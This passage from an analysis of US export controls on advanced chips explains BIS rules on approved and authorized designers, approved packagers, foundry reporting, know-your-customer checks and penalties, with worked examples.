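The planned increases are too small to prevent this. Between 2026 and 2029, the limit for packages without HBM rises by a third in total. The step from 7 to 5 nanometers raised transistor density by about half, and the step from 5 to 3 nanometers raised it by nearly as much again. A designer can use higher density to make a smaller die instead of adding transistors, but transistor counts in phones and laptops have mostly gone up.

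The error of passing restricted chips does not necessarily shrink in return, because designers have been getting more TPP out of each transistor. The A100 has a TPP of about 92 per billion transistors, and the H100 about 198. At the H100's ratio, a package with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the 4,800 threshold that applies regardless of die size. A package with 40 billion would have a TPP of about 7,900, though without HBM it would be much less useful for training large models.

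Nvidia's L4, a data center processor without HBM, has 35.8 billion transistors on a die of about 294 square millimeters. Its TPP of about 1,940 and performance density of 6.6 place it in 3A090.a. A chip like this exceeds the 2026 and 2027 limits by either counting method. In 2029 it would still narrowly exceed the limit by the density method, at 40.6 billion transistors, but would fall below it by a layout count. Both errors, flagging ordinary chips and missing AI chips, are likely to grow, because ordinary chips will gain transistors faster than the limits rise and AI chips will need fewer transistors to reach a given performance.

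## Approved and authorized chip designers

If a chip package's transistor count is too high to clear it, the foundry needs performance figures from the designer, and it may accept them only if the designer is approved or authorized. BIS chose the first approved designers. Authorized designers qualify mainly by where they are headquartered. BIS planned to make authorized status temporary from April 2026 but has postponed the change to December 31.

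### The first list of approved designers

The list is in supplement no. 6 to part 740 of the EAR, and BIS started it with 33 companies:

- US chip companies: AMD, Analog Devices, Broadcom, Cerebras, Intel, Marvell, Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Texas Instruments
- US cloud and internet companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft
- other US technology companies that design chips for their own products: Apple, Block, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Tesla and Western Digital
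- defense and aerospace contractors: BAE Systems, Inc. (the US arm of a British company), Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris and Raytheon
- European companies: Infineon, Nokia and NXP
- Asian companies: MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, and Mitsubishi Group and Sony from Japan

The approved list includes Block, a payments company that also designs chips for bitcoin mining. No South Korean company is on it, although Samsung designs phone processors and BIS put it on the separate list of approved packagers. Cerebras is the only listed specialist in AI processors founded in the past decade or so. Its competitors Groq and SambaNova are not listed, but they can still use authorized status because Group A:1 includes the United States.

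The agencies that chose these companies considered their export control records, any doubts about their ownership, the volume of their chip trade and whether they had long bought advanced chips. These criteria favor large, established customers. The agencies evidently did not require a clean record, since they chose Boeing and Raytheon. In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million, and Raytheon's parent $200 million, to settle State Department charges of export violations, some of which involved China.

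The list gives only names, without addresses or any statement about subsidiaries. BIS must have intended some listings to cover subsidiaries, because it listed Alphabet, whose chips come from its subsidiary Google. The "Mitsubishi Group" listing is harder to interpret because the group consists of independent Japanese companies with a common history but no common parent. A foundry cannot be sure which of them may attest.

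### What an approved designer must still supply

BIS approves the company, not its chips, so the designer must still attest to each chip's TPP and performance density. BIS prescribes no form for the data sheet or other attestation and does not ask for test results.

Data sheets for ordinary chips rarely list TPP, but TPP is usually the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. A phone processor that performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 50 × 8 = 400. That is below the 1,600 at which 3A090.a starts, so the processor isn't covered, whatever its performance density.

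AI chips need more care because some data sheets advertise a "sparse" speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros. BIS counts only the dense speed, measured without skipping zeros. If a chip is advertised at 180 trillion sparse 16-bit operations a second and its dense speed is half that, its TPP is 90 × 16 = 1,440. A foundry that used the advertised speed would get 2,880 and might wrongly conclude that the chip belongs in 3A090.a.

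Approved or authorized status can also help with chips that actually fall under 3A090.a. BIS offers a license exception to companies that develop and produce such chips, but only for designs from approved or authorized designers.

### How a company joins the list

A company applies by emailing BIS a request for an advisory opinion, which is ordinarily a letter explaining how the export rules apply to a planned transaction. BIS requires the applicant to provide:

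- its names, contact details and the physical addresses of all its sites;
- an account of its business, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and of any relationship with government or military organizations;
- the advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their uses, classification codes and performance;
- an explanation of how it will keep the required records;
- a signed certification that it will follow the rules for listed companies; and
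- its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials.

These requirements were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*. Companies applying to become approved packagers go through the same process.

The first 33 designers, including Nvidia and Boeing, joined before this process existed. The rule does not require them to make the same promises as new applicants, who must agree in writing to inspections. BIS said only that it would contact the 33 to ensure that they continued to comply.

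The End-User Review Committee decides on applications. It is the same interagency committee that decides which companies go on the Entity List. BIS borrowed the procedure from an older program for trusted foreign buyers, in which the committee must be unanimous to add a company but needs only a majority to remove one. The committee may consider:

- whether the applicant has engaged exclusively in "appropriate end-use activities", a phrase BIS does not define;
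- its compliance with US export controls, and its ability to meet the obligations of a listed company;
- whether officials should inspect its sites before approving it;
- how well it can guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources;
- its relationships with US and foreign companies; and
- the export controls of its home country and that country's support for multilateral control regimes.

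The regulation's list of criteria is open-ended. It does not include a long history of chip purchases, which was a factor in choosing the first companies, but BIS wrote in the preamble that the committee would keep applying that criterion. This would put new companies, which are the most likely to need the process, at a disadvantage.

BIS excludes any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. It argues that such companies could face significant pressure to give foundries false information to obtain restricted chips. Shareholders and branch offices don't trigger the exclusion, so an American company with a design center in Shanghai can be on the list. A Singaporean company with Chinese investors but no Chinese parent can apply, although the committee will see who owns it and may reject it for that reason.

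BIS was inconsistent about who else may apply. It described applicants in the preamble as designers planning to produce at least one chip in 3A090.a, but the regulation allows any eligible company to apply if it has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. The regulation's wording takes precedence, and it also makes more sense because a company that designs only network chips needs approved status to show that its products are outside 3A090.a.

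A rejected company can apply again, and a rejection does not create a new license requirement. Once listed, a company must promptly report material changes. It must request an amendment if its name or control changes, and request removal if it dissolves or can no longer meet its obligations. Any agency on the committee can propose removing a company, and the government can suspend or revoke a listing in whole or in part. BIS did not specify grounds for revocation, so a designer cannot be sure its approval will last the several years it takes to develop and sell a chip.

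### Authorized designers

An authorized designer does not need the committee's approval. It must meet three conditions:

- its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5;
- it is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there; and
- it agrees to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS each quarter.

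Until the end of 2026, any company that meets these conditions is automatically an authorized designer. BIS issues no certificate, so the foundry must determine for itself whether the customer qualifies.

BIS chose these places because they belong to multilateral export control regimes, have the authority to control key items or otherwise have reasons to ensure compliance. It also chose them because customers there account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most trade could continue without a license while BIS learned more about the companies involved. That revenue share is a poor guide to the number of designers elsewhere, because a few very large customers dominate foundry revenue.

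The second condition is difficult to apply to international companies. BIS did not explain whether a Taiwanese designer with an engineering office in Shanghai is "located in" China. If it is, many otherwise eligible companies would not qualify. The condition more naturally refers to the legal entity placing the order, but a foundry that relies on this reading bears the risk of being wrong.

### Chip-designing countries outside the system

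China is the largest chip-designing country whose companies can't become authorized designers, and excluding them is the purpose of the rule. The geographical test also excludes companies from Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because these countries are in neither A:1 nor A:5. India qualifies because it is in A:5.

Israel is probably the most important of these after China. Nvidia, Intel and Apple have large design centers there, and their approved status should cover the chips those centers design. Israeli start-ups such as Hailo and NextSilicon lack approved status. They can apply for it, but unlike Dutch or Japanese start-ups, they cannot use authorized status while they wait.

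Until November 2026, designers in these countries could still rely on a transistor count for their smaller chips. BIS has now withdrawn this option from many of them, as 이 (2026) describes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The change applies to designers located in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to those whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of them. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor count.

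A company headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia can now overcome the presumption only by joining the approved list. Companies headquartered in China cannot join the list, so they have no way to overcome it. A foundry must therefore treat even a modest Chinese phone processor as a 3A090.a chip if it is made at an advanced node.

Israel's position is less clear. It is in both Group D:4 and Group A:6, and BIS has previously exempted countries in both groups from some license requirements for AI chips. BIS's summary of the November rule describes the affected designers as those in destinations that need a license for such chips. If the exemption continues to apply, Israeli designers should still be able to use transistor counts. The summary does not mention an exemption, so an Israeli company needs to check the amended note.

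Another difficulty is deciding who designed a chip. Oppstar, based in Penang, Malaysia, designs chips for other companies and started with 16 nanometer designs (Chou, 2026, *Oppstar grows ASIC design ties with Japan, South Korea clientele*). If Oppstar designs a chip for a Japanese customer, the foundry has to know which of the two is the designer, because the Japanese company can be an authorized designer but Oppstar cannot. The January 2025 rule does not define "designer". The same question arises when an unlisted company hires Broadcom or Marvell, which are approved designers that also design chips for others. In that case the ambiguity could help the customer, because an approved company could attest to the chip.

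### The deadline that moved

BIS intended automatic authorized status to last about 15 months. After April 13, 2026, a designer would also need to have applied for approved status, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. A company that applied on April 13 and received no decision would have lost its authorized status on October 10.

On April 7, six days before the deadline, BIS issued a final rule that moved the deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. Automatic status therefore continued, and no company lost it in October. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview of the changes mentions a new date.

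BIS said the extension was needed because companies needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. The second reason suggests a backlog, but BIS did not say how many applications it had received or decided. It estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. These figures come from a paperwork estimate and cannot be used to calculate a success rate, since some of the 20 might have applied earlier. If BIS approved 20 more, the list would grow from 33 names to 53.

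There appears to be no public record of BIS adding a designer to the list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* shows that in June 2025 the list still matched the original, at least alphabetically through Nvidia. There also appears to be no published count of pending applications and no guidance on how the committee handles them. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) covers the treatment of AI chips for companies headquartered in D:5 countries and Macau, not designer applications.

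BIS also created an ambiguity when it changed the date. At the top of the April rule, it wrote that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026", after which applicants may be considered authorized for 180 days. This suggests a closing date for applications, with every pending applicant keeping its status until June 29, 2027. But BIS changed only the date in Note 1. Under the note, a company can apply after December 31, and its 180 days start when it submits the application. The law firm ArentFox Schiff read the original version the same way, as requiring an application within the past 180 days.

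The note is the binding text, and its wording penalizes companies that applied early. For any company that applied before July 4, 2026, the 180 days will have run out by December 31. A company that met the original April deadline could lose its status at the end of the year if BIS has not decided on its application, while a competitor that waited until late December would keep its status until the following June. BIS probably did not intend this, but it has not corrected the wording.

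### One start-up's timetable

Suppose a Dutch start-up designs a 5 nanometer chip for driver assistance. The chip has a TPP of 1,200, so it is outside 3A090.a regardless of its performance density. Its package contains no HBM but has a transistor count of 38 billion, which is too high to pass before 2029. The start-up is not on the approved list and uses TSMC as its foundry.

A start-up headquartered in the Netherlands is an authorized designer from January 31, 2025, because the Netherlands is in Country Group A:5. The start-up agrees to the quarterly reports and gives TSMC a data sheet with the chip's TPP and performance density. This overcomes the presumption, so it does not need to apply to the US government for anything.

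An authorized chip designer that applied for approved status on March 2, 2026, to be ready for the April deadline, would have remained authorized until August 29 under the original timetable. Because of the extension, its authorized status continues automatically to the end of the year, whether or not it has applied. After that, its status depends on when it applied. The table shows the outcomes under a literal reading of the note, assuming that BIS reaches no decision.

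| Application submitted | End of authorized status |
|---|---|
| Never | December 31, 2026 |
| March 2, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| October 1, 2026 | March 30, 2027 |
| December 30, 2026 | June 28, 2027 |
| February 1, 2027 | December 31, 2026, then again from February 1 to July 31, 2027 |

The start-up could try to protect itself by applying again in late December. BIS allows a company to reapply after a rejection, but has not said whether a second application filed while the first is pending restarts the 180 days. Whether a rejection ends authorized status early is also unclear. The note ends that status 180 days after the application and has no provision for ending it sooner. Read literally, it would let a company rejected by the committee continue to vouch for its own chips until then.

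If the start-up is approved before its status lapses, it can continue to supply data sheets, and TSMC no longer has to report on it each quarter. If its status lapses first, TSMC can no longer accept its figures and would have to treat the driver assistance chip as a data center chip under 3A090.a until the start-up is approved or the higher transistor limit takes effect in 2029.

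## Approved packaging and test companies

If BIS does not accept a designer's performance figures, only the company that packages the chip can overcome the presumption, by attesting that the package has few enough transistors. That company must be either the foundry itself or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) listed in supplement no. 7 to part 740 of the EAR. BIS started the list with 24 companies.

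### Why the check comes at packaging

A foundry can't tell from a wafer how many transistors the finished chip will have, because a designer can use the same die in several products. For example, AMD's largest server processors from 2022 use the same type of compute die as its desktop processors from that year. The server processors have twelve of these dies, which puts them far above the limit of 30 billion transistors. A desktop processor with two compute dies and a third die connecting them has only about 16.5 billion.

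The packager is the first company to have all the dies in one place and see whether HBM will sit beside them. It is also hard to bypass, because a bare die is useless until somebody packages it.

The drawback is that a foundry has to overcome the presumption before it ships a wafer, when the package does not yet exist. An OSAT's attestation to the foundry is therefore a forecast based on the customer's package design. BIS wrote that the foundry and OSAT could verify the transistor count by communicating with each other, but until the OSAT has built the package, they can only verify the planned count.

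### When the foundry packages the die

Under paragraph b of Note 1, a foundry may attest to the count if it packages the die itself at a location outside Macau and the Group D:5 countries. BIS reasoned that such a foundry will "know definitively" whether the finished item exceeds the limit and need not rely solely on its customer. The foundry already knows the process and die area, so the customer only has to supply the package design and the details of any dies it is buying elsewhere.

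The location condition applies only to packaging. TSMC makes 16 nanometer chips in Nanjing, and it could attest to their transistor count if it packaged them in Taiwan. The attestation also covers shipments between a foundry's own plants. If TSMC sends wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, that is an export from the United States, and TSMC can overcome the presumption with its own attestation.

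BIS does not vet foundries for this purpose. Paragraph b has no list and no condition about ownership, so a literal reading would let even a foundry headquartered in China use it if the foundry packaged the dies in another country. This matters little in practice because SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, is on the Entity List.

### When an approved OSAT packages the die

Paragraph c applies when the packager is on the list. The limits are the same, but the OSAT makes the attestation, and it usually lacks some of the information it needs. BIS did not set out how the companies should exchange it. The calculation more or less dictates the order:

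1. The customer tells the foundry which OSAT will package the chip. It tells the OSAT how many dies the package will hold, who makes them and whether there will be HBM.
2. The foundry gives the OSAT the transistor density of its process and the area of the die, or a count taken from the layout.
3. The OSAT adds up the advanced logic dies and sends the foundry an attestation that the total is below the limit.
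4. The foundry checks that the OSAT is on the list and that the designer may still use a transistor count, and then ships the wafers.
5. The OSAT packages the dies. It must overcome the presumption again before it ships the finished chips, and can now base its attestation on the actual package.

The last step provides some protection against a false plan. If the customer later asks for twelve dies in a package instead of two, the OSAT can no longer attest to a low count. If the customer wants its dies back unpackaged, there is no finished package to count. In both cases, the presumption still applies to the OSAT's shipment.

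BIS prescribed no form for the attestation and did not say whether one attestation can cover a product for its whole life or each shipment needs its own. It also did not require the OSAT to tell the foundry if the finished package differs from the plan, so a foundry would be wise to put that duty in a contract.

Because packaging takes weeks, the missing higher limit for 2028 also affects chips that are still being packaged at the end of 2027. If a foundry lawfully ships dies for a 33-billion-transistor package in December 2027 and the OSAT ships the finished chips in January 2028, the OSAT cannot clear them.

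### The first 24 companies

BIS published only the companies' names. Their headquarters or main operations are in the following places:

| Base | Approved OSATs |
|---|---|
| Taiwan (9) | Ardentec, ASE, Giga Solution, Micro Silicon Electronics, Powertech, Raytek, Sigurd, TSMC, UMC |
| South Korea (6) | Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, Samsung, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| United States (5) | Amkor, GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, QP Technologies |
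| Elsewhere (4) | Fabrinet (Thailand), HT Micron (Brazil), KESM (Malaysia), Shinko (Japan) |

The companies differ greatly in size. ASE and Amkor are the world's two largest OSATs, while QP Technologies is a small Californian company that specializes in prototypes and short production runs.

BIS says it started by identifying OSATs that were already producing applicable advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS and the other export control agencies then vetted them case by case, using open sources and other information available to the government. BIS did not publish its reasons for individual companies or say that anyone had visited their plants. It promised to contact the 24 to ensure they continued to comply, and reserved the right to impose reporting requirements on approved OSATs that raise concerns.

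Some of the choices are hard to reconcile with that method. HT Micron is known mainly for packaging memory, which is not logic, and Steco for packaging display drivers, which mostly come from older planar processes. HT Micron's South Korean parent, Hana Micron, is a much larger packager but is not on the list. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that tests Nvidia's AI processors, is also missing. Its omission doesn't harm Nvidia, because Nvidia can attest to its own chips' performance.

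Five of the 24 approved companies are foundries: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and UMC. A foundry can already attest to packages it assembles from its own dies, but approval also lets these five attest when they package another foundry's dies. It may also free them from the location condition, because paragraph c doesn't contain one. Samsung has a packaging plant in Suzhou and Intel has one in Chengdu. A foundry that packaged its own dies at such a plant would fail paragraph b, but on a literal reading it could still attest as an approved OSAT, which BIS probably did not intend.

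Ardentec, Giga Solution, Doosan Tesna and KESM mainly test chips. Approval seems of little use to a company that only tests, because paragraph c requires that an approved OSAT package the chip. In one passage of the preamble, BIS wrote more loosely that "processing" by an approved OSAT overcomes the presumption. "Processing" could include testing, and the passage does not mention a transistor count. The note is the binding text, so a foundry should not rely on that passage.

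There is no sign that BIS has added or removed a company since January 2025. In June 2025 the first 19 names in BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* were the original ones. The April 2026 rule changed only the dates for authorized designers. In November 2026, 이 still counted 24 approved OSATs, including the same six from South Korea. At least one listed company, Shinko, has changed hands. A group led by the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation took it over in 2025, so the rule requires Shinko to ask BIS to modify its listing.

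### Unlisted packagers and divided work

An unlisted OSAT may still package advanced chips. If an approved or authorized designer attests that a chip's performance is outside 3A090.a, that attestation overcomes the presumption regardless of who packages the chip. If no such designer can attest and the packager is unlisted, the foundry must treat the dies as 3A090.a chips, however small they are, and the packager must do the same when it ships the finished product. In their analysis for CSIS, Lin and Harithas warned unlisted OSATs that they could lose all the business in chips at 16/14 nanometers and below whose designers cannot make this attestation.

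Few designers now depend on the list. BIS has barred designers from China, Singapore, Malaysia and many other countries from using the transistor count, and designers from Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries can currently attest to performance instead. The list still matters to designers in places outside all these groups, such as the Philippines or Chile, and to designers in partner countries who refuse to be reported on. More designers could depend on it after December 31, 2026, when authorized designers that have not applied for approval lose their status. A Dutch start-up that lost its status could still sell a small chip, provided that the foundry or an approved OSAT packages it.

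Many customers also hire one company to package a chip and another to test it. The note covers the two simplest cases. If an approved OSAT packages the chip and an unlisted company tests it, the packager's attestation is valid, and the tester can rely on it when shipping the chip onward. If an unlisted company packages the chip and an approved one tests it, nobody can attest to the count.

BIS left open whether a company that only tests chips is an OSAT. Its definition describes OSATs as responsible for "assembling, packaging, and testing" chips. If a company has to do all three to qualify, the presumption doesn't bind companies that only test, but then it is odd that BIS put such companies on the list of approved OSATs.

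Packaging can also involve several companies. For some large processors, TSMC mounts the dies on a slice of silicon that connects them, and an OSAT such as ASE attaches the result to the base that carries it. BIS did not say which of them "packages" the chip. This matters only if one of them is not approved. In that case, the best candidate is the company that completes the package, because the limit applies to the final packaged chip. But a cautious foundry would want approved companies to do every packaging step.

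### Dies from a second foundry

The transistor count includes every advanced logic die in the package, whoever made it. Suppose a customer orders a 150 square millimeter die from TSMC's 5 nanometer process and a 180 square millimeter die from Samsung's 8 nanometer process. At commonly quoted densities of 138 million and 61 million transistors per square millimeter, the dies count as 20.7 billion and 11 billion. Each foundry's die is below 30 billion, but the package has 31.7 billion. It exceeds the limit in 2026 but would pass in 2027 if it contains no HBM.

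If ASE packages the two dies, it has to obtain the density and area from both foundries. Foundries treat process details as confidential, and BIS did not require them to share the figures with a packager and did not say whether the packager may use the customer's figures instead. Paragraph d prevents a foundry or OSAT from relying on the customer's classification of a chip but does not mention the inputs to a transistor count. A packager that uses the customer's figures risks relying on the kind of unverified claim that BIS wanted to eliminate, though it can measure the die's area itself.

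If TSMC does the packaging, Samsung has to overcome the presumption before it sends TSMC its die. Samsung isn't packaging that die, so the natural reading is that paragraph b does not help it. It can use paragraph c because TSMC is also an approved OSAT. The Japanese foundry Rapidus was not among the 24. If Rapidus had made one of the dies, it could attest to the whole package when it shipped the finished chip, but TSMC could not use that attestation to send Rapidus a die.

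A customer might also add a second foundry's die after the OSAT has given its attestation. The attestation then no longer describes the final package, so the OSAT cannot use it to ship the chip. BIS did not address how this affects the first foundry, which has already shipped its wafers on evidence that was correct at the time.

### Chinese-owned packagers and plants in China

As with approved designers, no company can join the list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This excludes China's three largest packagers and their foreign subsidiaries, although some of the subsidiaries are in countries whose own companies can become approved OSATs. JCET has plants in South Korea and Singapore, Tongfu runs a plant in Penang in which AMD has a minority stake, and Huatian controls the Malaysian packager Unisem.

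Excluded Chinese-owned packagers can still package chips for designers that can attest. AMD is an approved designer, so its data sheets can overcome the presumption for ordinary processors that go through the Penang plant. The excluded packagers lose the customers that need a transistor count. Ownership by investors is harder to judge because BIS did not explain in the rule when an investment firm counts as an ultimate parent. Wise Road Capital, a Beijing investment firm, bought the Singaporean packager UTAC in 2020.

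The reverse case is an approved company with a plant in China, such as Amkor in Shanghai. Paragraph c has no location condition, so an attestation for chips packaged there appears to be valid. BIS may have intended this, because it justified paragraph c by the credibility of companies the government had vetted. But it excluded Chinese companies from the list because they could face pressure to supply false information, and staff at a foreign company's plant in China could face similar pressure. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging at plants in China, even those run by an approved OSAT, which is stricter than the text requires.

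In 2025, Lin and Harithas advised Chinese designers to move their packaging to approved OSATs outside China, whose attestations could still clear the designers' smaller chips. That advice is out of date because the November 2026 rule no longer lets them rely on the transistor count.

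## What foundries must check, report and keep on file

BIS requires foundries to check authorized designers and report on them every quarter, because the government has not vetted these customers as it vetted the approved designers and packagers before listing them.

### The quarterly report

Section 743.9 of the EAR requires a report from any foundry that makes chips in 3A090.a, or chips presumed to be in it, for an authorized designer. OSATs do not file this report. BIS chose foundries because only a few can make such chips, while they work with many more designers and packagers. A foundry no longer has to report on sales to a designer once that designer joins the approved list.

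It is unclear whether foundries must report ordinary chips. If an authorized designer's data sheet overcomes the presumption that a network chip is in 3A090.a, then on a literal reading the foundry can leave that chip out of the report. The report would then cover only actual AI chips and chips without a valid attestation, and BIS would learn nothing about most authorized designers. BIS evidently wanted the reports to cover more. It wrote in the preamble that these designers may overcome the presumption if their foundries comply with the reporting requirements, which makes little sense unless the foundries report those chips. It is safer for a foundry to list every advanced logic chip it makes for an authorized designer.

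Each report must contain:

- the foundry's name and address, at the top of every page;
- the designer's name, address and contact person;
- a completed know-your-customer form; and
- for each category of chip sold that quarter, the designer, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity.

BIS does not ask for the chip's TPP, its transistor count, the name of the packager or the shipping address. An official who doubts a designer's performance figures would have to request the data sheet separately. The reported quantities are more useful because BIS receives reports from every foundry, so it could notice a designer that splits a suspiciously large order between TSMC and Samsung, which neither foundry would see on its own.

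The first reporting period ended on April 30, 2025, but it began on January 31 according to the preamble and on January 15 according to the regulation. January 15 is an odd start date because it falls one day before the rule took effect and 16 days before anyone had to comply. The regulation is binding, and a foundry that counted from January 15 also covered the preamble's shorter period.

The regulation and BIS's preamble to it both set May 31, 2025 as the deadline for the first report, but they differ on most later deadlines. The regulation allows 30 days after each reporting period ends, while the preamble lists calendar dates.

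| Reporting period | Deadline under the regulation | Deadline in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 to April 30 | May 30 | May 31 |
| May 1 to July 31 | August 30 | August 31 |
| August 1 to October 31 | November 30 | November 30 |
| November 1 to January 31 | March 2 (March 1 in leap years) | February 28 |

A foundry can avoid the problem by always using the earlier date. The November 2026 rule also amended the parts of the EAR that contain the reporting and record-keeping duties, so foundries should prepare their next report from the amended text.

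### The know-your-customer form

BIS worded all 21 yes-or-no questions on the form so that "yes" is the worrying answer. Seven concern the designer's legitimacy, three its presence on government lists, three its corporate affiliates and other parties to the sale, and eight general warning signs. For each "yes", the foundry must explain how it resolved the matter. The form was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*.

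Several questions are meant to expose shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and place orders for somebody else. For question 1.G, the foundry compares the designer's account of its business with public corporate records. BIS gives the example of a supposedly large enterprise whose filings show only a few employees. Question 4.B is whether the quantity ordered fits the company's size.

The second group of questions relies on the Consolidated Screening List, a searchable compilation of US government lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. A listed company can easily avoid a match by registering a new name. Question 2.C is harder to evade because the foundry must check whether the designer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with a listed company. BIS did not say whether former employees count, but it presumably had in mind an engineering team that has just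 left a listed company to found a new one.

Other questions cover the destination and the price. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other companies and have no use for chips, so a customer that names one as the final destination (question 4.C) may be hiding the real recipient. A customer that pays more than the market price (4.G) may be unable to buy the chips lawfully. Custom chips have no public market price, but a foundry can compare the price with what it charges other customers for similar wafers.

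Question 3.A concerns companies in the designer's corporate hierarchy with headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country. It covers subsidiaries and ultimate beneficial owners as well as parents, so it is broader than the ownership test for authorized status. A Taiwanese designer with a Chinese subsidiary can be authorized and still require a "yes" to this question.

Some of the questions will produce many false alarms. Question 1.B, for example, is whether the designer's website has an IP address in a different region from its office, which is true of many honest companies that rent web hosting abroad. The foundry can usually resolve a false alarm like this in minutes.

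None of the 21 questions covers the chip's design or performance, which is a more serious limitation. A well-funded front company with a real office, real engineers and a clean record could pass them all, and the foundry would still depend on the company's data sheet for those details.

BIS treats an unresolved "yes" as a red flag, so the foundry must investigate and resolve it before proceeding, or turn to BIS. The form is part of a report that the foundry files after shipping the chips, sometimes four months later. The form therefore serves its purpose only if the foundry completes it before the sale.

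Since November 2026, BIS has also required foundries outside the United States to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This can include a minority investor who would not appear in the answer to question 3.A. The requirement is part of BIS's new control on data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies.

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on the list. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that change suspended until January 10, 2027. During the suspension, a parent on the list means a "yes" to question 3.B and an investigation. If the suspension ends, the subsidiary will face the same license requirements as its parent.

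### Records, approved designers and packagers

A foundry must keep each completed form for five years. Under the EAR, that period starts with the export, or with a later event such as a reexport or diversion that the foundry learns about. The January 2025 rule added only these forms and the records of applications for approved status to the record-keeping list by name. It did not mention data sheets or transistor counts, but the EAR's general record-keeping rules should cover them. A foundry has good reason to keep them anyway, because they are its evidence that it overcame the presumption.

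Foundries don't have to complete the form for approved designers, but BIS wrote in the preamble that they must continue to carry out technical and customer checks on both approved and authorized designers and report the results. The reporting requirement goes beyond the regulation, which requires no quarterly report on approved designers. The duty to check follows from the general duty to act on red flags. For example, if an approved designer asked for delivery of a supposed phone chip to a supercomputing center, the foundry would have to find out why.

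The law firm WilmerHale explains in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* that the new checks add to a foundry's existing due diligence duties. It also notes that BIS has no list of approved foundries. Even TSMC therefore cannot gain an exemption by passing a government review.

Unlike a foundry, an OSAT does not have to complete the form or file a quarterly report, but it must overcome the presumption for its own shipments, follow up on red flags and keep records. When the foundry delivers bare wafers, the OSAT knows more about where the finished chips are going. The foundry still has to answer the question about the final destination, so it needs that information from the OSAT or the designer.

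### Knowledge, mistakes and penalties

BIS can fine a foundry for an unlicensed shipment even if the foundry believed it did not need a license. Administrative penalties under the EAR rest on strict liability, so BIS has to prove the violation but not a guilty state of mind. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in 1993, in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*.

A false data sheet doesn't change the chip's classification, so it doesn't fully protect the foundry that relied on it. BIS did not include a safe harbor for foundries that ship a restricted chip in good faith.

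Good faith affects the size of the fine. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS considers how much the company knew, how good its compliance program was and whether it reported the violation itself. The calculation starts at no more than half the value of the transaction for an ordinary violation that the company discloses, but can start as high as the legal maximum for an egregious violation that it does not disclose.

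The maximum penalty per violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $374,474 after the January 2025 adjustment. For large wafer orders, twice the transaction value is far greater. Sophgo's wafers reportedly cost roughly $500 million, and twice that is about $1 billion, which matches the penalty TSMC may face.

BIS can also take away a company's export privileges, a penalty that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists alongside fines and imprisonment. Losing them could hurt a foundry more than a fine would, because foundries depend on American equipment, spare parts and software. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations and go up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

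Some prohibitions in the EAR do depend on "knowledge". For example, a company may not go ahead with a sale if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The EAR define knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids facts it could have learned. A foundry therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions, and an unexplained "yes" in its files would be strong evidence against it.

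A foundry that fails to file a quarterly report violates the rules even if every chip it sold was harmless. The EAR prohibit false statements to BIS, including those made through another company, so a designer that gives a foundry false information for the report is liable too.

### An order from a small designer

Suppose that in December 2026 a start-up in Dublin with 14 employees asks TSMC to make and package a million 5 nanometer chips for $100 million. The start-up's data sheet describes a video processor for security cameras with a TPP of 1,100. The package has a transistor count of 41 billion, which is too high to overcome the presumption, so TSMC has to rely on the start-up's performance figures. Ireland is in Group A:5, and the start-up has agreed to the quarterly reports, so it appears to be an authorized designer.

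TSMC works through the form and has to answer "yes" to five questions.

| Question | What TSMC finds | What TSMC must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.B: website location | The website's server is in the United States | Confirm that the start-up rents web hosting there, then continue |
| 1.G: corporate records | The start-up claims 200 engineers, but its filings show 14 employees | Stop until it knows who designed the chip |
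| 3.A: corporate hierarchy | A Hong Kong company owns 40 percent and may be the ultimate beneficial owner | Stop until it knows who controls the start-up |
| 4.B: quantity | A million chips is a large order for 14 people | Stop until it sees evidence of real demand |
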